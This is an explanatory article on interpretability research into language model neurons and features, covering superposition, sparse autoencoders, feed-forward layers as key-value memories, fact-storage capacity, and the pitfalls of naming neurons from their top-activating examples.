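# Neurons and features in language models, studied across whole datasets

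## What are neurons and features, and what does a dataset-wide study measure?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are learned during training rather than set by hand. Anyone with a copy of the weights can read every intermediate number the model computes, but working out what those numbers mean is much harder. Interpretability researchers try to do this. One approach is to run a very large amount of text through the model and record when each internal unit becomes active.

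### One token through a transformer

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the embedding table. The last token, "in", gets the same vector whichever landmark the prompt names, so at this point its vector contains no information about the Colosseum.

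That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only by writing to it and reading from it. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and this is how something about the Colosseum can reach the position of "in". The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. For layer number *i*, the update is a plain sum:

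rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + attentionᵢ + feedforwardᵢ

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector at "in" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the model predicts well, "Rome" has one of the highest probabilities.

### Neurons

The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and the neurons are inside them. A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. It has a vector *k* that detects a pattern and a vector *v* that it writes. Its activation, the number it takes at one token position, is

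a = σ(k · x + b)

Here *x* is the residual stream at that position, rescaled to a standard size, and *b* is a learned constant. The product k · x is large when *x* points the same way as *k*. The function σ is nonlinear, and the simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds *a* times *v* to the residual stream, and the layer's whole output is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. The letters *k* and *v* stand for key and value, names that come from viewing the layer as a memory. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research relies on. The medium-sized version of GPT-2 has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in all.

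More recent models complicate the picture. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families use gated neurons, which have two detecting vectors:

a = Swish(g · x) × (k · x)

Swish is roughly a smoothed ReLU. The activation is strong only when *x* matches the gate vector *g*, but its sign depends on k · x. The same neuron can therefore add *v* to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. A researcher who looks only at the highest activations may miss what the neuron does when its activation is negative.

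### Features and superposition

Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one recognisable property of the text. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

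A feature, as distinct from a neuron, is a property of the text that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They prefer the last but admit that it is slightly circular. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that there is still no satisfying formal definition, and that later work has refuted the assumption that every feature is a single direction.

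The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, a model could track three features (French text, legal text and baseball) with two neurons that can take negative values, by giving the features directions 120 degrees apart. We can read off a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding the two products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

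| Features present | Neuron A | Neuron B | French reading | Legal reading | Baseball reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and legal | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the reading is perfect. When two are present, the right two show up, but at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out and none can be read. So the scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning they are rarely present together. All three features affect neuron A, so it looks muddled on its own even though the features are distinct.

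Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter vector h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct *x* as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The features are synthetic, and each is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. One network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were never zero, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

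This shows that superposition can happen in a network whose features the experimenters chose. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real models, and Sharkey and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis that may be merely useful.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is active only on the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is active on the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

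### The privileged basis

Even if features are directions, and most directions don't line up with a neuron, neurons are worth studying because the function σ acts on each neuron's number separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). But if we rotate the inputs counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU, and rotate back, we get (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of axes, so the axes along which the nonlinearity works are special. Interpretability researchers call them a privileged basis. They make features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but don't guarantee it.

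The output of the feed-forward layer has no such axes. It goes into the residual stream, and every part of the model reads from the stream or writes to it through a learned matrix. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to compensate, and get a model that produces the same outputs with different numbers in the stream's coordinates. In theory, the 300th coordinate of the stream is therefore no more meaningful than a random direction.

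Trained models depart somewhat from the theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million weights and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer. They ruled out the rescaling step and rounding errors as causes, and tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of its updates separately for each coordinate.

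The distinction still matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that carry subject-verb agreement (the choice of "are" after "The parents") in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the layer's output. They suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference.

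### Sparse autoencoders

Where features don't line up with neurons, researchers can try to learn their directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that they train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large learned set, its dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, an encoder computes an activation for each learned feature, and a decoder adds up the features' directions:

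fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

This time *x* is the vector of activations to rebuild, eᵢ detects feature *i*, dᵢ is its direction, and *b* and cᵢ are learned constants. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. In the French, legal and baseball example, an ideal dictionary would have three entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The training objective doesn't measure what a feature means or how the model uses it. Researchers disagree about whether the learned features are a better unit of analysis than neurons.

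### From one prompt to a whole dataset

Many researchers studying a model's internals start with a single prompt and look for the units that led to the answer. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, contrast this kind of tracing, which explains a specific example, with a global analysis that would help researchers reason about the model more broadly. A dataset-wide study instead starts with a unit and varies the text.

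Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, through GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, to test whether the neurons of one model had counterparts in the others. For the medium-sized model, a full record would be a table with a column for each of the 98,304 neurons and a row for each token, or close to ten trillion numbers. That is too many for anyone to read, so researchers have to summarise them, and the summary they choose determines what the study can find.

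A study can measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and another quantity, such as a second neuron's activation, as in Gurnee and colleagues' study, or a label like "this token is French". The calculation multiplies the two quantities' deviations from their averages at each token, averages these products over all tokens, and divides by both standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the calculation with randomly rotated directions in place of the other models' neurons. If the rotated directions had matched as well as the neurons did, the matches would not have been evidence of anything particular to neurons.

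Another common summary is a list of top examples. Researchers sort the tokens by a neuron's activation, keep the top few dozen, and look for what they have in common. Averages, such as a neuron's mean activation on one kind of text or the share of tokens on which it is active at all, are even cruder.

All of these discard information. Fifty top examples out of 100 million tokens are 0.00005% of the record, and an average can hide a neuron that responds strongly to one rare word. The corpus also matters, because a neuron for Korean will look dead in a study that uses only English text.

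### Four claims about a unit

If a neuron activates strongly on French text, calling it "the French neuron" can mean four different things: that it correlates with French, predicts it, causes French output, or stores knowledge of French. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that papers in the field often use causal language when their evidence shows only association.

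The neuron correlates with French if its activation tends to be higher on French tokens than on others. It predicts French if we can use its activation on new text to tell whether a token is French. A neuron can correlate with a property but predict it poorly when the property is rare. Suppose the neuron is active on 90% of French tokens and 1% of all others, and one token in a thousand is French. Then only about 8% of the tokens that activate it are French. Researchers often test prediction with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property from the activations of many units at once.

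Neither claim implies that the model uses the neuron, and testing that requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, in which researchers fix a unit's activation at zero or at its average over a dataset and observe how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Either way, ablation removes everything the unit was contributing, so it can't show which contribution mattered.

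Activation patching is a more selective method that copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which of them carry the answer. For example, we can run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. We then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the activations of some chosen units with the saved ones, and measure how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences that call for a location, so any shift has to do with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out units related to the prompt's language.

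When activations are copied between two runs of a model, the direction of copying affects which components appear to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Replacing either component's activations in the intact run with those from a run on random words breaks the answer, so both are necessary. In the other direction, copying the neuron's activations from the intact run into the run on random words restores the answer, but copying only the head's does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

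In real models, disabling a component can make it look less important than it is, because another component sometimes takes over part of its function. Any patching result also holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

There is now a fair amount of evidence that a neuron or feature can predict a property of the input without causing the model's behaviour. *CRANE* (2026) examines neurons selective for particular languages and points out that intervening on them may not impair the model's use of that language. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features and found that closeness to the probe's direction did not identify the features that drive the model's behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap between prediction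 and causation for balanced brackets, where the correct structure is known exactly.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching some positions flipped the model's answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the objects' positions, but patching those positions did not change the answer.

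The strongest claim is that a neuron stores a fact, meaning that the information is in the neuron's own weights. Changing those weights should then change the model's answers about that fact, however someone phrases the question, without affecting its answers about unrelated facts. A successful ablation does not establish this. If disabling a neuron makes the model stop answering "Rome", the fact may be stored in that neuron, but it may equally be stored in an earlier layer whose output the neuron passes on, or spread over many neurons, with this one happening to be necessary for this prompt.

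## In what sense is a feed-forward layer a memory?

The view that feed-forward layers store facts goes back largely to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Geva and colleagues wrote all of a layer's neurons as a single equation:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of the matrix *K* is one neuron's key, the matching row of *V* is its value, and *f* is the nonlinear function, such as ReLU. This is the formula for a single neuron applied to the whole layer at once, without the learned constants. They set it beside the equation for a neural memory, a component that Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2015 for looking things up inside a network:

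MN(x) = softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V

A neural memory compares the input with every key, turns the matches into multipliers that add up to one, and returns the sum of the values, each scaled by its multiplier. A feed-forward layer does the same, except that its multipliers, which Geva and colleagues call memory coefficients, don't have to add up to one.

For example, suppose the input is x = (1, 2) and a layer has three neurons with keys (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.5, 0.5). The products of the input with the keys are 1, −2 and 1.5. ReLU turns these into coefficients of 1, 0 and 1.5, so the layer's output is v₁ + 1.5v₃. The table compares this with the softmax version and adds a second input that matches none of the keys.

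| Input | Coefficients with ReLU | Shares with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 0, 1.5 | 0.37, 0.02, 0.61 |
| (−1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |

On the second input the feed-forward layer returns nothing, while the neural memory has to return some mixture of its values.

Attention also has keys and values, but the model computes them from the tokens in each prompt. The keys and values of a feed-forward layer are weights, so they stay the same for every prompt. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, distinguishes the two for this reason. It also reports a hypothesis about why feed-forward layers work with ReLU, even though an exponential function like the one in softmax would retrieve more precisely. ReLU's looser matching may allow several unrelated facts to share the same keys.

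Sukhbaatar and colleagues pointed out the resemblance between the two equations in 2019. Geva and colleagues then asked what the memories contained.

### What the keys matched

They used a model that is tiny by current standards, with 247 million weights in 16 layers. Each layer had 4,096 neurons, for 65,536 keys in all. It was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia.

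They picked ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each key, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. A prefix runs from the start of a sentence up to some token, so "I love dogs" has three: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They gave the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients for each key to graduate students in language processing, who looked for any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students called a pattern shallow if it involved repeated words and semantic if it involved a shared topic.

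They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common from layer 10 up. One key in the first layer responded to prefixes that ended in "substitutes", whereas one in the last layer responded to sentences that shared few words but were all about television shows.

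A key from layer 5 shows what "shallow" means here, because it matched the word "press" regardless of its meaning. Of its top 25 prefixes, 21 end with that word. In some of them a player has to press a button, and in others somebody is talking to the press.

Geva and colleagues also checked the difference between layers without relying on human labels. They took 1,600 keys, removed one token from each key's top 50 prefixes, and measured how much the coefficient changed. Removing the last token changed it more than removing the first, as expected if keys match the ends of phrases, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

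I'd expect most readers to overestimate what the labels show, so it helps to be concrete about them.

A pattern had to cover only three of the 25 prefixes, and only one person labelled each key. Keys averaged 3.6 patterns each, so a typical key responded to more than one thing, and calling one "the key for television shows" is a simplification.

### Reading a value as a list of tokens

A neuron's value is a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so we can apply the unembedding and softmax to it as if it were the final state of the stream:

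p = softmax(v · E)

Here *E* is the unembedding. In the toy layer, suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (3, 0) for "Rome", (2, 1) for "Italy" and (0, 2) for "Europe". The scores for v₁ are 3, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. The model multiplies the value by a coefficient that changes with the input, so these probabilities mean little. But the ranking is informative, because a positive coefficient never changes the order of the tokens.

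The projection assumes that a layer in the middle of the model writes to the same embedding space that the unembedding reads at the end. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive. To test it, they took the prefix that activated each key most strongly and checked whether the token that followed it in the training text was also the top token of the neuron's value. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The rate of agreement rose from layer 11 onward, reaching about 3.5%.

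The paper compares this with a rate of 0.0004% for a token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000. That baseline is easy to beat because some tokens are much more common than others. Always guessing "the" would be right a few percent of the time on ordinary English text. A stricter test would shuffle the values among the keys of a layer and count how often keys and values still agreed.

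The individual cases are more convincing than the average. Geva and colleagues took the 100 values that put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16, and compared each with its key's top 50 prefixes. For 46 of the 100 values, the top token was the correct next token for at least one prefix. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, which was correct for 92% of the prefixes, including one that ended "owing in large". Another value had "jail" as its top token, which was correct for only 4%.

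A neuron that completes "owing in large" with "part" has memorised a phrase rather than a fact such as where the Colosseum is. Geva and colleagues studied patterns and likely next tokens. They did not test whether the model knew particular facts, and they did not change any neuron to see how the output responded. In terms of the four claims about a unit, they showed that keys correlate with patterns in the text and that some values would favour a fitting next token.

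### Many memories at once

The word "memory" suggests that the layer finds one matching entry and returns it. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training set through the model and found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once, or roughly 400 to 2,000 of them. The layer's output is the sum of all their contributions, and a sum can favour a token that none of its parts favours. The toy layer shows how, if v₃ = (0, 1):

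| Vector | Score for "Rome" | Score for "Italy" | Score for "Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| v₃ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| v₁ + 1.5v₃ | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

One value's top token is "Rome" and the other's is "Europe", but the output's top token is "Italy", which both values rank second. In every layer examined in the real model, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its memories in at least about 68% of cases. The exceptions were mostly easy predictions. In these cases, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens 43% of the time. Very common patterns may therefore each have a nearly dedicated neuron.

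The same thing happens between layers. In about a third of cases, the residual stream already ranked the model's final answer first within the bottom few layers. When a feed-forward layer did change the leading token, the new leader was usually a compromise that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. Geva and colleagues suggest that the layer may sometimes act as a veto, lowering the leading token's score so that another token takes its place.

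Larger and more recent models also combine many neurons. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten largest activations in a middle layer at each token and set the rest to zero. These ten activations accounted for 16% of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Even a perfect explanation of the ten most active neurons at each token would therefore leave most of that variance unexplained.

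### Gated layers

The 2020 equation doesn't quite fit the gated neurons of current models. A common version of the gated layer, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes, is called SwiGLU. With one matrix *G* for the gate vectors and another, *K*, for the second set of detecting vectors, the layer becomes

FF(x) = (Swish(x · Gᵀ) ⊙ (x · Kᵀ)) · V

The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry. The output is still a sum of values, each multiplied by a coefficient, so the key-value reading still applies. But each coefficient now depends on two matches, and researchers don't agree on which vector to call the key. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) calls the vector without the Swish function the key and treats the gate as strengthening or weakening it. Ye and colleagues instead use "key" for the vector with Swish.

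A bigger change is that coefficients can be strongly negative. In the toy layer, the second neuron's key is (0, −1), whose product with x = (1, 2) is −2, so ReLU set its coefficient to 0. If the neuron also has a gate vector of (1, 0), the gate's product with x is 1. Swish of 1 is about 0.73, so the coefficient is 0.73 × (−2), or about −1.46, and the layer subtracts about 1.46 times the neuron's value from the stream. This reverses the neuron's ranking of tokens, so it suppresses those it would otherwise promote.

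The projected list of top tokens is therefore only half of the description. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both *k* and *v* swaps the top and bottom of the value's token list but leaves a gated neuron's behaviour exactly the same, because the two minus signs cancel. Whether "Rome" appears at the top or the bottom is thus an accident of training, and a researcher has to read both ends together with the sign of the activation. They also found many neurons whose gate vector and second detecting vector seem to stand for the same concept despite being nearly at right angles, a pattern they call double checking.

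A better match may not need to produce a larger coefficient, although the loose analogy with retrieval suggests that it should. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* replaced Swish with a function that falls back towards zero when the gate's match is very large. At 9 million and 30 million weights, the new models performed within about 0.1% of ordinary SwiGLU models. Suppressing the large values did make models already trained with Swish worse, so those models had come to depend on them.

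### A literal lookup table

Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple have a more basic objection to the 2020 reading. A memory needs a query, and the query for a layer in the middle of a model is a vector that the earlier layers have produced by mixing information from many tokens. Because nobody can list all the possible queries, Geva and colleagues had to search the training text for prefixes that activated a key and ask people what those prefixes had in common.

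Jaiswal and colleagues trained models in which every possible query to a feed-forward layer is known in advance. Attention works as usual, but each feed-forward layer receives only the embedding of the current token, with no information from the rest of the prompt. This leaves one possible query per token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 in total. The researchers can therefore compute each layer's output for every token in advance and store it, which makes the feed-forward layers a literal lookup table. When they grouped tokens by their coefficients in the first layer of a model with a billion weights, punctuation marks, personal names and places formed separate clusters.

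The design loses some performance, but giving part of the feed-forward weights access to the context again recovered much of the loss. An ordinary feed-forward layer is therefore useful partly because it responds to combinations of information that attention has brought together, which a table of tokens cannot do. Other recent designs keep the standard layers and add a separate memory. *More Than Memory* (2026) lists several, including DeepSeek's Engram, and treats the output of an ordinary feed-forward layer as a signed write to the residual stream rather than as a retrieved record.

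### How much a model can store

Researchers have also studied storage by measuring how much a model can learn before it reaches its capacity, without examining its internals. They measure this amount in bits. A fact that picks out one of eight equally likely answers carries three bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people, with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. Because the attributes were random, they knew that each person added about 47.6 bits of information. They trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million weights and calculated the knowledge in each from its loss on the tokens that express the facts. This measure ranges from zero for a model that guesses at random to the full amount of information for one that is certain of the right answers.

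When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak fell to about 1 bit per weight. A dataset might cover 10 million people whose names come from a pool of 160 million. Each name adds about 4 bits, and the whole dataset carries around 516 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, storing it takes a model with roughly 260 million weights.

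*How much can language models memorize?* estimates a higher capacity for GPT-style models, about 3.6 bits per weight, using data with no patterns to generalise from. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

These figures are for whole models, so they don't show where the knowledge is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers from some of their models and found that, after 1,000 exposures, the remaining weights still stored about 2 bits each. These smaller models held less in total, but attention evidently stored facts at the same rate. At 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers lowered the rate by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers thus seem to make facts quicker to learn, at least in this setting, but they aren't the only place facts can be stored. Gated layers did somewhat worse than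 plain ones at 100 exposures, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to gated layers being harder to train.

Researchers also disagree about how capacity grows. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can memorise is proportional to its size. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think that short training and limited tuning produced that result. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each model every fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest model that could recall all of them. That width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

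This looks like far more than a few bits per weight if we count only the attention and feed-forward weights, whose number grows with the square of the width. That count leaves out the embedding table, which grows with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed and each weight has limited precision, so as the number of facts increases, a growing share of the information must be in the embeddings.

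### Layers built to store facts

Another way to find out whether a feed-forward layer can store facts is to build one that does. To match the capacity figures, it can't use the most obvious design, one neuron for each fact. In a model whose residual stream has 1,024 coordinates, a plain neuron has 2,048 weights. A fact with a million possible answers carries about 20 bits. At 2 bits per weight, one neuron has room for around 200 such facts, so an efficient layer has to spread facts over shared neurons.

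Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a recipe for doing this without any training. Each fact is a pair of vectors, sᵢ for the subject and tᵢ for the answer. (They call these keys and values too, but they are the inputs and outputs of the layer, not the vectors of its neurons.) The layer stores a fact if its output for sᵢ matches tᵢ better than any other answer. The recipe has three steps:

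1. Choose two matrices, *A* and *G*, at random. For each subject, compute the hidden activations h(s) = As ⊙ Gs, as in a gated layer without the Swish function.
2. Set the output matrix to the sum, over all facts, of tᵢ times h(sᵢ)ᵀ.
3. To look up a fact, feed in its subject sⱼ. The output is the sum of all the answers tᵢ, each multiplied by h(sᵢ) · h(sⱼ).

The multiplier in the last step is roughly proportional to (sᵢ · sⱼ)². If the subject vectors have length one, the right answer gets a relative weight of 1, and an answer whose subject overlaps with the query by 0.1 gets 0.01. The interference from a single wrong fact is tiny, but it adds up over many facts. For *F* facts, *m* neurons and a stream with *d* coordinates, Garcia and colleagues prove that the total is at most about a constant times √(F log F / md). Keeping the total below the signal takes a number of weights proportional to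 F log F.

No design can do fundamentally better if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. With *F* subjects and *F* possible answers for each, there are F^F possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes F log₂ F bits.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, had already come close to this limit. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either attention or the feed-forward layer, which fits the experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li. Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, then gave a construction in which the number of weights needed to store facts grows at the same rate as in trained layers. Their best version needs 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the design of Nichani and colleagues for the same number of facts.

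The proof of optimal storage assumes that subject and answer vectors point evenly in all directions, which those of real language models don't. For other arrangements, the number of weights needed rises as the vectors become more crowded. Inside a transformer, attention also delivers a noisy copy of the subject vector, so the right answer has to score clearly higher than the others. The proof assumes a limit on this noise and covers only a single layer. Layers trained by gradient descent still store the same facts with 6 to 10 times fewer weights than the best construction, so training must find a more efficient arrangement that the theory doesn't yet describe.

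### The form of a memory and the storage of facts

The equation FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V holds for every plain feed-forward layer, including an untrained one with random weights, so a layer can have the algebraic form of a memory without storing any facts. Garcia and colleagues prove a similar identity that lets them rewrite almost any feed-forward layer as a memory of examples, but the "stored" outputs are simply whatever the layer produces.

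In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a model that works in nearly this way. The model had to memorise random facts about 4,096 subjects, each with up to 16 relations such as birthplace or occupation. When it could learn its own embeddings, each subject's embedding came to contain all its answers added together, each readable by a different linear map. The feed-forward layer then picked out the one that matched the question.

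A single neuron can do a simple version of this. Let *s* be a number between 0 and 1 that carries part of the answer about birthplace, and let *r* be 1 if the question is about birthplace and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(s + 10r − 10) outputs *s* when r = 1 and 0 when r = 0. It has a key and a value like any other neuron, but it contains no information about anyone's birthplace.

To test this account, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained model, invented new random facts, and gave each subject a new embedding that encoded its new answers. The frozen feed-forward layer retrieved many of these answers correctly, though it could not have memorised them because the facts didn't exist when it was trained. In a comparison where the embeddings stayed random throughout, the model had to store the facts in its other weights, and memorising 16 relations took a stream at least four times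 as wide.

Garcia and colleagues ran roughly the opposite experiment, starting with a feed-forward layer that already stored the facts. They kept that layer fixed while training a one-layer transformer on synthetic sentences about books and their authors. They then changed 10% of the authors by swapping in a different feed-forward layer and left the rest of the model alone. The model gave the new answers for the changed books and the old answers for the others, even when the questions were paraphrased, with a combined score of 0.999 out of 1.

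The layers that Garcia and colleagues built from random matrices also show that a layer can store facts without interpretable neurons. Each neuron contributes to every fact and has random detecting vectors, so there is no reason to expect its top examples to share a meaningful pattern. Conversely, the selecting neuron in the birthplace example would look interpretable, since it is active only on questions about birthplace. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron stores a fact.

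Pretrained language models may combine the two arrangements. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them to recover facts about people from the vector at the last token of each person's name. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first, the probes averaged 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. So some of the information is available from the start, and the layers in between add more or make it easier to read. But the probes show only that the information is present. They don't show whether feed-forward weights or attention supplied it.

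## What does a given neuron respond to, and how can its top examples mislead?

The most common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to read its top examples, as Geva and colleagues' students did when they labelled keys. Researchers run a corpus through the model, sort the tokens or sentences by the neuron's activation, read the top ten to few dozen, and name the neuron after something those examples have in common.

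Each step involves choices that can change the name, and even a small gap in the corpus can change it. For example, *FADE* (2025), a method for evaluating feature descriptions, found that a feature for line breaks had a poor description because preprocessing had removed line breaks from the text.

Short lists of examples make coincidental patterns likely. If a pattern counts when it fits at least three of ten sentences, a property found in a fifth of the corpus's sentences will qualify in 32% of random sets of ten. Sentences have many properties, so a determined reader will often find one that fits.

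In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and report that reading only the top examples leads to concise, specific descriptions that miss much of what activates a feature. Random samples of the activating text cover more contexts. Samples spread evenly over the levels of activation can lead to descriptions that are too broad.

Finally, a study needs a control. Without one, nobody knows whether the same reader would have found a pattern in any list of sentences.

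### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly the procedure can go wrong in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a 2018 Google language model that learned to fill in missing words. It puts a marker token at the start of each input, and the researchers used the final layer's vector at that marker to represent the whole sentence. They call the vector's 768 coordinates neurons.

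They ran 624,712 sentences through the model: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia samples, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

The top sentences for neuron 221 differed from one dataset to another. On the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who looked only at the Quora questions could reasonably have called it a neuron for song titles.

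To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the same space, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern had to fit at least three sentences to count.

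| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

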